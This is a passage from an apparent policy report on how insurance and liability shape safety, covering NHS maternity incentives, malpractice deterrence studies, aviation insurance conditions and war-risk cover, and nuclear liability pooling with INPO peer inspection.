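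The discounts may not have caused the difference, because good management could explain both a hospital's success in its assessment and its clean wards. Fenn, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Risk Management Standards on Patient Safety*, extended the data to 2008 and tested statistically for this problem. They found no sign of it at the higher levels, and concluded that reaching a higher standard had probably helped to reduce infections. But such a test can miss a problem, and the government was pressing all hospitals to reduce MRSA in those years. The result is still better evidence than the anaesthesia counts, because it compares many hospitals and measures infections instead of claims.

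It is better evidence about the standards than about the discount, because a hospital might have improved after an assessor found a fault, whatever the discount. At Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells, a trust in Kent, investigators attributed the deaths of 90 patients to outbreaks of another infection, *Clostridium difficile*, between April 2004 and September 2006. The scheme's assessors had criticised the trust in January 2006 for having no infection control programme for the coming year, although the trust had told the government that it met the national standards on infection. The trust held only level 1, and a possible extra 20% off its contribution had not been enough to make it fix the problem in time.

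### Paying maternity units to comply

Since 2018 NHS Resolution has used a similar incentive in maternity care, where mistakes are especially costly. Maternity accounted for 40% of its clinical payments in 2025/26. Under the Maternity Incentive Scheme, each trust pays an extra 10% on top of its maternity contribution. A trust that declares it has completed all ten safety actions gets this money back, along with a share of what other trusts forfeited. The actions include investigating deaths properly and having enough midwives. A trust that completes only nine gets no refund, but it can apply for a smaller grant to help it catch up. In the scheme's sixth year, trusts each paid between £140,000 and £3.86 million into the scheme, according to NHS Resolution's *A year in the Maternity Incentive Scheme* (2025).

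The share of trusts that complied fully rose from 53% in the first year to 84% in the sixth and at least 90% in the seventh. But trusts largely report their own compliance, and many reports were wrong. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust, the subject of England's largest inquiry into poor maternity care, received almost £1 million in 2018, weeks before inspectors rated its services inadequate (BBC, *Shropshire baby deaths*). In the trust's *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (2020), its chief executive admitted that it had lacked evidence for its declarations for the first two years and promised to repay the money.

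Leeds collected almost £4.9 million over two years in which it reported meeting all ten standards. In June 2025 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, rated its maternity care inadequate. NHS Resolution then asked the trust to recheck its declarations, and Leeds had to return all the money. It later received £2.1 million from the fund that helps struggling trusts to comply. The BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care* reports that 24 trusts had to repay money over the scheme's first four years, 18 of them more than once.

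NHS Resolution requires a trust's chief executive and board to approve each declaration, and it compares some answers with national data. But the refund depends on completing every action, so a trust that falls slightly short on one has a large financial reason to call it complete. If NHS Resolution finds out, the trust returns the money and may face embarrassment and questions from other authorities, but financially it is little worse off than if it had told the truth. Some of these trusts may also have honestly misjudged their performance.

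NHS Resolution has since added more outside checks, and over time they have led to fewer downgrades. In the sixth year, external verification downgraded no trusts. That could mean trusts had become more accurate, but at Leeds only an inspection of the care itself exposed the error.

Researchers at The Healthcare Improvement Studies Institute in Cambridge evaluated the scheme by analysing data from 120 trusts and interviewing 35 people who ran it or worked under it. Clark summarises the results in *NHS Resolution Maternity Incentive Scheme report*. Most people agreed that the money made boards take maternity safety seriously, and some staff called it a "fantastic lever" for getting equipment and colleagues they might otherwise have been denied. Others said that proving compliance had become an "industry" that took time from patients. The researchers also checked whether claims over brachial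 plexus injuries, in which a difficult birth damages the nerves of a baby's arm, fell after staff had trained for such emergencies, but it was too early to tell because parents often claim years later.

The full evaluation, which NHS Resolution published in March 2026, found some correlation between compliance and rates of stillbirth and newborn death, but no statistically significant link. Once nearly every trust declares full compliance, few others remain for comparison. In 2023, 1,500 fewer families experienced a stillbirth or newborn death than in 2013, but the scheme began only halfway through that decade, and other national programmes had the same aim. There had been little improvement in brain injuries from lack of oxygen around birth, although reported cases have recently fallen.

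NHS Resolution has responded by cutting the scheme's detailed requirements from 155 in the fifth year to 84 in the sixth and 36 in the eighth, which began in April 2026. It says the new version will concentrate more on outcomes. The scheme has clearly changed what boards discuss and what hospitals document, but nobody has yet shown that it has prevented injuries.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

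The incentives in England and the discounts in American anaesthesia both rely on the threat of liability. If that threat does little for patients, an insurer that passes it on through prices will not do much either.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) tested this in the American military. In the years it covered, active-duty personnel could not sue for malpractice if a military hospital treated them, but could if a civilian hospital did. Their families could sue in either case. The study compared the care of active-duty patients in military and civilian hospitals, then made the same comparison for families and retirees to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. It also examined what happened when a military hospital closed and its patients had to go to civilian ones.

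Frakes and Gruber studied the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and found that hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue. These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018), but there was no evidence that more of them died or had to return to hospital. The threat of lawsuits evidently changed what doctors did, mostly by making them order more tests, without making patients measurably healthier.

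Military personnel are younger and fitter than most patients, so they may have less to lose from a missed test. Doctors in military hospitals also treated families who could sue, and may have practiced the same way with all their patients, which would make any effect look smaller. These doctors were more likely than other American doctors to be salaried, and they did not buy their own malpractice insurance.

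*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines five states that capped compensation for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, while leaving patients free to recover lost wages and medical bills. It compares hospitals in those states, before and after the caps, with hospitals in states that made no such change, using hospital records of avoidable harm such as surgical instruments left inside patients. Some kinds of non-fatal harm became more common after the caps. A report on California's cap by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) puts the increase in adverse events at 16%, based on what it calls the best available research.

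Black told Relias Media that the harm starts to increase soon after a state changes its law and continues to rise steadily. That is consistent with hospitals gradually losing interest in safety. But the increase also included infections from intravenous lines, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Hospitals may have relaxed their safety efforts generally, or something else may have changed in those five states.

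Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no decline in quality after states capped damages. They did find signs of improvement when states changed the legal definition of negligence to require better care from doctors. This suggests that lawsuits may do more good when the law specifies what doctors should have done than when lawsuits only cost more.

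The broadest survey, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), covers 37 studies published since 1990. Most found no link between the threat of liability and the quality of care. Some studies measured several outcomes and so appear more than once below.

| What the studies measured | Studies | No link with liability | Limited evidence, or a link in some analyses |
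| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside maternity care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Counting studies in this way can hide a real effect, because a small study may fail to detect it. The editorial *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), published in the same issue of the journal, argued that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it combined subtle changes in state law, which many doctors may not have noticed, with more direct measures such as claims and premiums. The review also appeared before the final version of Zabinski and Black's study. The studies are not all independent of one another, since Michael Frakes co-wrote the review, the military study and the 2016 paper.

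Even so, the weight of the evidence is against a large effect from the kind of liability American doctors now face. This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts for people who pay a flat premium. Doctors still fear the unpleasantness of being sued, but they can guard against it by ordering another scan. The studies provide less evidence about what would happen if premiums depended closely on how careful each doctor was, because malpractice insurers have hardly tried it.

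### Why claims files seem to have done more than premiums

An anaesthetist with a high premium in 1983 knew that accidents were expensive, but could not learn from the premium how to avoid them. The claims files showed the same few failures in hospital after hospital, and pointed to equipment that could detect them in time. The monitor's $5,000 cost was an obstacle until a mandatory standard required everyone to use one, so that the whole specialty could share the savings.

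The price of insurance still mattered. Without that pressure, the profession might have been slower to look for answers, and insurers might not have opened their files to outsiders. It also helped that Harvard's hospitals owned their insurer and so kept the savings.

Maternity care suggests that how much claims data can improve safety depends heavily on the problem. English obstetric claims make up about 12% of new clinical claims by number, excluding general practice, but 55% by value. NHS Resolution therefore has detailed files and a strong financial reason to study them, and it regularly publishes what it learns. Yet progress on birth injuries has been slow. A baby's heart rate during labour is much harder to interpret than the fairly clear warning a pulse oximeter gives an anaesthetist, and a good response may depend on a midwife, an obstetrician and an operating team all acting quickly.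 American insurers and hospitals have also tried training and other safety programmes in maternity units, but there is little good evidence about their effects. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of attempts to control the cost of claims in several countries, found only 14 reports that met its criteria, four of which compared results before and after a change without a control group.

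Claims files include accidents that led to a claim but not operations that went well, so they can show how patients come to harm but not how often. They are also slow to yield lessons. The claims in the 1989 monitoring study ranged from recent to 15 years old, and when a technology changes quickly, lessons that old could be useless.

NHS Resolution has tried to shorten the delay. Since 2017 its Early Notification scheme has required trusts to report certain serious brain injuries soon after birth, whether or not the family has made a claim. The original deadline was 30 days, according to *Maternity safety* by HFMA, the association for health service finance staff. Early reporting lets investigators examine what went wrong while staff still remember it. NHS Resolution expects to publish an evaluation of the scheme in 2026/27.

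## Conditions written into the policy: insurance in aviation

Aircraft insurers control their customers' conduct much more directly than malpractice insurers do. A typical policy on a private aircraft specifies who may fly it and what training they need, and the insurer can refuse to pay for a crash if the owner ignored these terms. American insurers first tried to select pilots and aircraft systematically in the early 1920s, before any federal law governed civil flying.

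### Underwriters try to regulate flying

Underwriters at Lloyd's of London wrote the first aviation policy in 1912, according to Bogardus (2005), but few others followed until after the First World War. Cowles's *Aircraft Insurance*, an actuarial paper from about 1919, explains how an American insurer set its first rates. The insurer charged $125 per aircraft to cover injuries to people on the ground and damage to property, and 60% more if the aircraft was used for stunts or lessons. Cowles admitted that both figures were conjecture. To price cover for pilots injured at work, the actuaries used the army's wartime training records. Even after leaving out accidents during stunts and half of those from collisions, they expected about 9% of pilots flying 400 hours a year to die in a crash each year.

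Cowles thought safety depended heavily on the pilot's fitness, and that insurers could not build a sound business until the law required every pilot to hold a licence and pass a new examination at least once a year.

In 1920 the underwriters' national association turned to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation that had already helped insurers classify cars by risk. From July 1921 the association's members agreed to insure aircraft against fire, theft and collision only if UL had registered them. UL (2019) recounts that insurers had previously relied on pilots' own statements, in which many exaggerated their flying hours or left out accidents. To register a pilot, UL required a medical examination and wrote to two referees in the industry. Registration lasted a year, and UL suspended it after any crash. UL also offered a certificate of airworthiness, for which an inspector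 filled in a 17-page report on the aircraft and then watched from the ground as it flew.

By 1925 UL had registered 44 aircraft and 47 of the country's roughly 1,200 civil pilots. It had certified only 11 aircraft as airworthy, though it had recruited about three times that many inspectors.

The scheme could influence only people who wanted insurance, which the law did not require. *Dangerous Gypsies*, a 1920s article in Time, counted 12 accidents in one year at established flying companies and 122 among travelling "gypsy" pilots. Many of these pilots bought old military aircraft for a few hundred dollars and neglected repairs. They badly needed inspection, but they had hardly any reason to buy a policy because they had so little to lose.

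UL's history says it was becoming clear by 1923 that the government would have to manage the industry. Aviation needed airports, marked routes and traffic laws that applied to everyone, and an insurer could not stop an uninsured pilot from flying into an insured one. Industry leaders pressed for federal action because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without it, according to a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and establish airways.

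Federal rules did not immediately make insurance easy to buy. Stafford (2003), in *Reed Chambers, the Rise of an Aviation Entrepreneur*, describes the case of Florida Airways, one of the first American airlines to carry passengers and mail on a schedule. After a hurricane wrecked two of its aircraft in September 1926, Chambers, its president, asked an insurer's agents for a policy. They wanted to send an inspector first, at $25 a day plus expenses for about a month, and would not promise to insure the airline afterwards. Chambers dropped the idea when he learned that the inspector was not a pilot. One of the airline's aircraft later crashed, killing the pilot and two passengers. The passengers' families received $80,000, and the airline declared bankruptcy.

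Chambers later co-founded an aviation insurance group. Such groups let dozens of insurers share the risk while a few specialists did the underwriting. *Aviation Casualty Insurance*, a later actuarial paper, reports that three groups wrote most aviation insurance in the United States. An aircraft owner who disliked one group's terms therefore had few others to try.

### Moving to a faster aircraft

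A modern policy usually lists the pilots who may fly the aircraft, and the insurer reviews their experience before adding them. Many policies also have an "open pilot warranty", which lets other pilots fly occasionally if they meet set minimums. *Understand Your Pilot Warranty*, a guide from the broker Sunset AIS, includes a sample clause that requires other pilots to have at least 500 hours in command before flying the owner's Diamond DA40, a four-seat aircraft. Policies also commonly require a current medical certificate for the pilot and a valid airworthiness certificate for the aircraft. These conditions cost insurers little because they rely on licences and inspections that the government already requires.

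Suppose a dentist has flown 400 hours in a small Cessna with fixed landing gear and wants to buy a Beechcraft Bonanza, which is faster and has retractable landing gear. The dentist first fills in a pilot history form. On UC Santa Barbara's form, pilots list their hours in different kinds of aircraft, the training schools they have attended and any recurrent training.

Most insurers would want the dentist to fly at least 10 hours with an instructor who knows the Bonanza well, according to *Transitioning to a higher performance aircraft*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Federal rules also require instruction and an instructor's approval for this kind of aircraft, but set no minimum number of hours. The dentist may pay more in the first year, and the premium often falls once a pilot has over 100 hours in aircraft with retractable landing gear.

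The conditions become stricter if the dentist later buys a turboprop. The insurer will expect the dentist to complete an approved course for that model and retrain every year. It may also require a safety pilot, often from the training school, to fly along for at least the first 25 hours. For a jet that one person can fly, the safety pilot usually stays for 50 to 100 hours. Cessna's *Transitioning from Piston to Jet in One Step* says pilots usually need 500 hours to move to a jet and closer to 1,000 to fly one alone.

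Suppose the dentist lends a $500,000 aircraft to a friend who has 300 flight hours, although the policy requires 500, and the friend crashes it. Insurers refuse claims when pilots do not meet such requirements, according to PNC's *The Not So Friendly Skies*. American courts disagree about whether an insurer may refuse a claim when the breach did not contribute to the crash. Either way, the dentist has a strong reason to check the friend's logbook before lending the aircraft. The threat of a refused claim works without anyone monitoring the flights, because an aircraft owner has at least the aircraft to lose. But anyone the friend injures may have no policy to claim on.

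### Do the conditions prevent accidents?

These conditions plausibly prevent accidents, but nobody appears to have published a good test of whether they do. AOPA's *Insurers value recurrent pilot training* asserts, without giving accident figures, that few things reduce risk more effectively than regular training. AOPA has a commercial partnership with an insurance broker, but would presumably recommend training anyway.

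The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has found many crashes in which pilots met the federal minimums but lacked enough experience or training in the aircraft they were flying. This suggests that insurers are right to ask for more than the law does. But total flying hours can be a poor measure of whether a pilot is prepared for a particular aircraft. In one of the NTSB's examples, a pilot with 15,150 hours, including about 5,075 in a similar model, lost control of a recently purchased King Air turboprop shortly after departure and died. Almost any minimum-hours clause would have allowed the flight, although a course on the new aircraft might have helped.

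Insurers could probably learn more from their own files. If an insurer lowered its minimum from 500 flight hours to 300, researchers could compare claims from owners whose friends became eligible to fly with claims from owners at insurers that kept the old limit. They would also need to know how much each aircraft flew, because a clause that keeps inexperienced pilots on the ground will reduce accidents even if those pilots learn nothing from it.

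### Compulsory cover for airlines

American airlines managed without a general legal duty to insure for decades. When the Civil Aeronautics Board proposed one in December 1952, Bernhard, a lawyer for the airlines' trade association, called it a complete departure from the board's previous regulation. Three sets of rules now require cover, mainly so that victims can collect compensation:

- **The Montreal Convention**, a 1999 treaty on international flights, tells governments to make their airlines carry "adequate" insurance for their liability under the treaty. An airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a limit, which was about $171,000 in 2014 and has since risen.
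- **EU Regulation 785/2004** applies to flights into, out of, within or over the European Union. It sets minimum cover of about $379,000 per passenger at 2014 exchange rates. Cover for people on the ground depends on the aircraft's weight, from about $1.1 million for the lightest to nearly $1.06 billion for the heaviest.
- **Part 205** of the American aviation rules requires $20 million of cover per aircraft for harm to people and property outside it. For passengers it requires $300,000 multiplied by three quarters of the seats, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, which gives the amounts for 2022.

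The minimum passenger cover for a full 180-seat airliner is $40.5 million under the American rule and about $68 million under the European one. The minimum is the same whether the airline's safety record is excellent or poor. The European Commission's proposal for the EU rule, *On insurance requirements for air carriers and aircraft operators* (2002), is concerned with compensation and fair competition between airlines. It bases the cover for people on the ground on the aircraft's weight, because a heavier aircraft can do more damage, and does not require insurers to inspect anything. It would also let an airline use a bank guarantee instead of a policy.

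Part 205 goes further in protecting victims by forbidding insurers to exclude an accident from the required cover because the airline broke a safety rule. The insurer must pay the victims, although it may then try to recover the money from the airline. This is fairer to passengers than the dentist's policy, but it leaves the insurer with a weaker threat against airlines that break the rules. Legislators must choose between protecting victims and strengthening that threat whenever they make liability insurance compulsory.

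Insurers can still charge careless airlines more. Prices vary with an airline's safety record, maintenance and fleet age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*. But the world's airlines paid only about $2.3 billion for basic insurance in 2011, or 80 cents per passenger. If a safer airline paid a quarter less, it would save 20 cents per passenger. Airlines have much stronger reasons to avoid crashes, including the risk of losing customers or being grounded by a regulator.

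### Who takes care when liability moves

In the 1970s and 1980s, American manufacturers of small aircraft faced a surge in lawsuits, some over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Their liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that this raised prices, cut sales of new aircraft by 90% and left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet increased the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. A recession also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole decline.

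The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most manufacturers' liability for aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. After a crash in such an aircraft, the owner, the pilot and their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the law because they feared that manufacturers would stop making small aircraft.

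The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok saw this as a natural experiment. Usually, when liability shifts from manufacturers to customers, both change their behaviour, so the two effects are hard to separate. But a manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago. If accidents fell as soon as the manufacturer's liability ended, the cause was probably a change in how people flew or maintained the aircraft.

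In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each aircraft's age, model and year of manufacture, and for nationwide trends. An aircraft had about a 0.74% chance of an accident each year, and the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced this by 0.084 percentage points, or about 11%. The reduction was 13.6% in the version they published in 2012, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

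Most of the first estimate comes from 1994, when about 70% of the fleet lost this protection at once. The researchers therefore also looked at aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed, and found a fall of 11.6%. They found no fall when they ran the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a decline of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance.

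Owners seem to have become more cautious. They retired some old aircraft sooner, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from an already low level. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since the pilots in these should be closer to a random sample. After the law, more of these pilots wore seat belts, filed flight plans and had the aircraft inspected in the year before the accident.

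The safety gain may be smaller than the 11% fall in accidents per aircraft, because part of that fall came from aircraft that stayed on the ground. Serious accidents did not decline, and the results implied that minor accidents had almost disappeared, an effect Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought too large to believe. They also calculated that the law would prevent about 58 deaths a year. This assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the rest, although pilots already had strong reason to avoid a fatal crash, regardless of who would pay for it.

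The study is still good evidence that people take more care when they bear more of the loss. It does not show that manufacturers' liability is useless, because manufacturers stayed liable for an aircraft's first 18 years and so kept most of their incentive to design it well. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that pilots have an unusual amount of safety information and are heavily regulated. Customers who know less about a product, or have less control over it, might not respond the same way.

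Insurers may have contributed to the change. An insurer that pays an owner for a crash can often seek some of the money from the manufacturer, but the law ended this for older aircraft. Insurers therefore had a reason to tighten conditions or raise premiums. Helland and Tabarrok had no data on owners' policies, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from pilots' own caution and how much from insurers' demands.

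### The week the insurers withdrew

War-risk insurance covers airlines against war, hijacking and terrorism, and insurers have traditionally been able to cancel or reprice it with seven days' notice. Doing so can keep aircraft out of danger. Shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991, the price of cover for a flight to or from Israel rose from $6,000 to $125,000, and Pan Am and TWA suspended their flights there. But insurers do not always act in time. Many airlines flew over Iraq in 2014 until the FAA restricted such flights that August, weeks after a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines flight over Ukraine, killing 298 people.

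Before September 2001, airlines paid only about 2 cents per passenger for war-risk cover, according to FlightGlobal. On 17 September, six days after the attacks, insurers gave the world's airlines notice that they were cancelling most of their liability cover for war and terrorism. FlightGlobal reported that each airline kept only $50 million of cover, when it was commonly thought to need $1.5 billion. Insurers offered to replace the policies at much higher prices. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that Air France calculated its insurance costs would rise tenfold, and that many airlines warned they would cancel all flights if they had no cover.

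Airlines could not simply fly without war-risk cover, because the banks and leasing companies that owned or financed their aircraft generally required it, as did some airports and governments. Insurers could have grounded one careless airline by refusing to cover it, while its competitors kept flying. Instead they refused every airline at once, regardless of its security, and governments would not let air travel stop.

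All 15 members of the European Union arranged temporary cover, initially for about a month, on terms listed in the European Commission's *The repercussions of the terrorist attacks in the United States* (2001). Britain set a price of 25 cents per passenger for the first $750 million of cover and 50 cents above that, but waived it for the first 30 days. Italy charged nothing. Private cover was already returning by October, at about $3.10 per passenger, but governments kept extending their schemes. By May 2002 the Commission was about to approve a third extension, according to Agence Europe's *Public insurance coverage of airlines against risks of "war and terrorism"* (2002).

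The American programme lasted much longer. In October 2001 a group of 16 insurers began selling war-risk cover to airlines whose governments had not stepped in. The head of AIG, one of the 16, soon asked the US government to stop competing with them (Insurance Journal, 2002). But in January 2014 the government still insured airlines that flew 99% of American carriers' passenger miles. Its cover had no deductible, and the law capped the premiums. An airline could expect little reward from such a policy for improving its security. Governments instead pursued security through direct rules, such as those requiring stronger cockpit doors and baggage checks.

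The American programme expired in December 2014, after most large airlines had gone back to private insurers. The FAA can still sell an airline up to 90 days of war-risk cover if its insurer cancels.

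## Compulsory cover, shared liability and peer inspection in nuclear power

Governments rescued the airlines after insurers withdrew, but in nuclear power the American government stepped in before the first commercial reactor opened. Utilities in the 1950s feared that one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base premiums. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an early actuarial paper, called the public's "unreasoning concern" about radiation the hardest factor to assess. Insurers eventually pooled $60 million of cover per plant. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), this was four times the most they had offered any other American industry. But a bad accident could cost far more than $60 million.

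The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy insurance, capped their liability and committed federal money to cover damage beyond what the private insurance would pay. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with contributions from the industry, so each owner now shares the cost of the others' accidents.

### Who pays after an accident

The owner of a commercial reactor must take on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. After a severe release of radiation, the owner gives up most legal defences, so its liability is in effect strict. Victims therefore have one company to sue, and suppliers do not compete with the owner for scarce insurance.

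The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out where the money would come from:

- **The site's own policy** pays the first $500 million, the most that private insurers will sell.
- **Retrospective premiums** pay the next $15 billion. These are payments that the owners of all 95 participating reactors owe after one of them has an accident, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, bringing the total with the site's policy to about $16.3 billion.
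- **Congress** decides what happens above that. The industry owes nothing more, and the Act does not specify where any further money should come from.

If an accident at a plant with one reactor did $20 billion of damage to its neighbours, insurance adjusters would first pay evacuees' living expenses from the site's policy, which would soon run out. The owners of all 95 reactors, including the one that failed, would then owe $165.9 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the last of the money would arrive in the seventh year. Because the fund could not cover every claim, a federal court would have to approve a plan for dividing it. Victims would still be $3.7 billion short unless Congress paid.

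The arrangement spreads the cost widely, which also spreads the reward for preventing an accident. Suppose the chance of this accident is one in 10,000 a year, and a better backup pump would halve it. The pump would prevent $1 million of harm a year on average, divided as follows:

| Who saves | Average saving per year |
| --- | --- |
| The reactor's owner, on its own retrospective premium | $8,000 |
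| The site's insurers | $25,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $780,000 |
| Victims or taxpayers, above the cap | $187,000 |

If the pump costs $500,000 a year, it is well worth buying, but liability gives the owner almost no reason to buy it. The owner would also lose a valuable reactor in the accident, though it can insure against much of that loss too. Together, the other owners have a great deal to gain, but this comes to only about $8,000 a year per reactor. None of them would send an inspector to a competitor's plant for that amount, although it would make sense for them to share the cost of inspectors.

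No American nuclear accident has yet led to liability claims larger than the site's own policy could pay. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million of cover available. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Adjusters advanced cash to families who had evacuated, and some families later returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

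### How the insurers price and inspect a plant

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers with 23 members in 2019, writes the liability policy for every American nuclear power site. It cannot calculate its prices from past catastrophes, because there have been none. A paper by ANI staff, *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, calls the process "primarily qualitative".

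ANI's underwriters consider a reactor's type, size and location, and whether a containment building fully encloses it. They then compare its operating record with those of the other reactors they insure, and raise or lower the premium. Size and location usually affect the premium most, according to a chapter by Arceneaux and colleagues that relies heavily on ANI's own account. An owner can do little about size or location once the plant is built.

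Even a generous premium credit would save a reactor's owner little. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 10% credit would be worth $110,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in that much revenue in less than three hours.

ANI also returns much of what it collects. It sets aside roughly three quarters of each premium to pay claims, holds the money for ten years, and then refunds part of it according to the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it refunded $53 million, or 92% of the amount it had set aside in 2008. Refunds are larger when the industry has fewer claims, but a plant's share does not depend on how much its own care helped to keep claims low.

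American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) probably influences plants more through inspection. Its engineers visit plants to gather information for pricing and recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe. ANI describes these visits in *Engineering for Safety* as a supplement to other inspections. Trout, who proposes similar cover for AI developers, points out that ANI can share its findings freely with policyholders because it has no competitor to copy them. The point comes from John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), which also studies pollution and healthcare cybersecurity and concludes that insurance can make firms in emerging technologies safer.

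Inspectors look for whatever is likely to produce a claim, which may not be a meltdown. Forbes (1980), who worked for ANI, wrote that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of loss for the pool. ANI's inspections concentrated on a plant's programmes and management, including its radiation protection. The attention to radiation protection was useful to workers, but an insurer worried about exposure claims may study dose records more closely than flood defences.

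Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, compares insurance premiums with measures of nuclear safety and finds a relationship. It is hard to tell which affected the other, because insurers charge less when plants become safer. Premiums also change for reasons other than safety. The liability premiums in ANI's refund plan fell from $75 million in 1990 to $32 million in 2000, then rose to $72 million in 2003 without a comparable increase in the danger from reactors. After the attacks of September 2001, several companies left the pool because they feared terrorism at nuclear plants, and in 2003 ANI raised its policy limit by half.

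### The industry begins to inspect itself

Reactor owners had carried compulsory insurance for more than 20 years when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power and threatened every company that owned a reactor.

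Within a year, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta to write standards and inspect plants. Its annual budget was $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. The libertarian magazine hoped that a body like INPO, answering to insurers, would replace the NRC, but INPO worked alongside the agency.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including specialists on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work and checks equipment and documents. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, reports the rating to the company's chief executive, and tells the heads of other utilities how the plants compare. Executives find it harder to dismiss criticism from a colleague who runs a better plant than from a government inspector, whom they can fault for never having run one.

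INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Some of its authority comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only NEIL sells this cover, and its members must belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance and break the NRC's rules. NEIL has also used INPO's ratings in setting premiums.

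NEIL has more reason than ANI to care about how well a plant runs, because it pays for damage to the plant itself and for income lost while the plant is out of service. It publishes a loss control manual, which its members' engineers approve, and sends its own staff to evaluate plants. NEIL aims for every insured plant to present about the same risk (NEIL, 2020), which suggests it would rather bring a weak plant up to standard than charge a higher premium.

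NEIL can charge each member utility up to ten times its annual premium if it runs short of money, although it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. It requires members to have a good credit rating or provide collateral to make sure that they could pay.

### INPO and the managers of Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

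INPO usually shared its criticisms only with a plant's managers. After Peach Bottom's managers ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and to the NRC. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a local watchdog group, INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry" in its report, and the company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), a history of INPO. Trout cites the episode as evidence of INPO's power, since both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

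Few insurers or licensing boards have ever removed the head of a large company. But INPO's private warnings had not worked, and the executives left only after the NRC had kept the plant shut for ten months. The company was earning nothing from its two reactors and had to satisfy its critics before it could restart them, which gave the board an urgent reason to listen to INPO's criticism of the management.

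The threat of retrospective premiums probably played little part. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the total cover for an accident at about $660 million. The site's own policy provided $160 million, and roughly 100 reactors shared the other $500 million. Carelessness at Peach Bottom could therefore cost the owner of a well-run reactor only about $5 million in premiums. The owner could lose far more if another accident led the NRC to impose expensive new rules on every plant, or the public to demand their closure. Rees's title refers to this mutual dependence. Congress raised the retrospective premiums sharply in 1988, after INPO had become influential.

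### Why reactors became more reliable

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO was created. In 1980 they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output, and in 2000 about 88%. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, but by the 2000s the average was below one. The NRC also tracks precursors, which are equipment failures and other events that could have led to a meltdown if more had gone wrong. Arceneaux and colleagues report that these generally declined over the ten years to 2020, although two categories stayed flat. The NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025.

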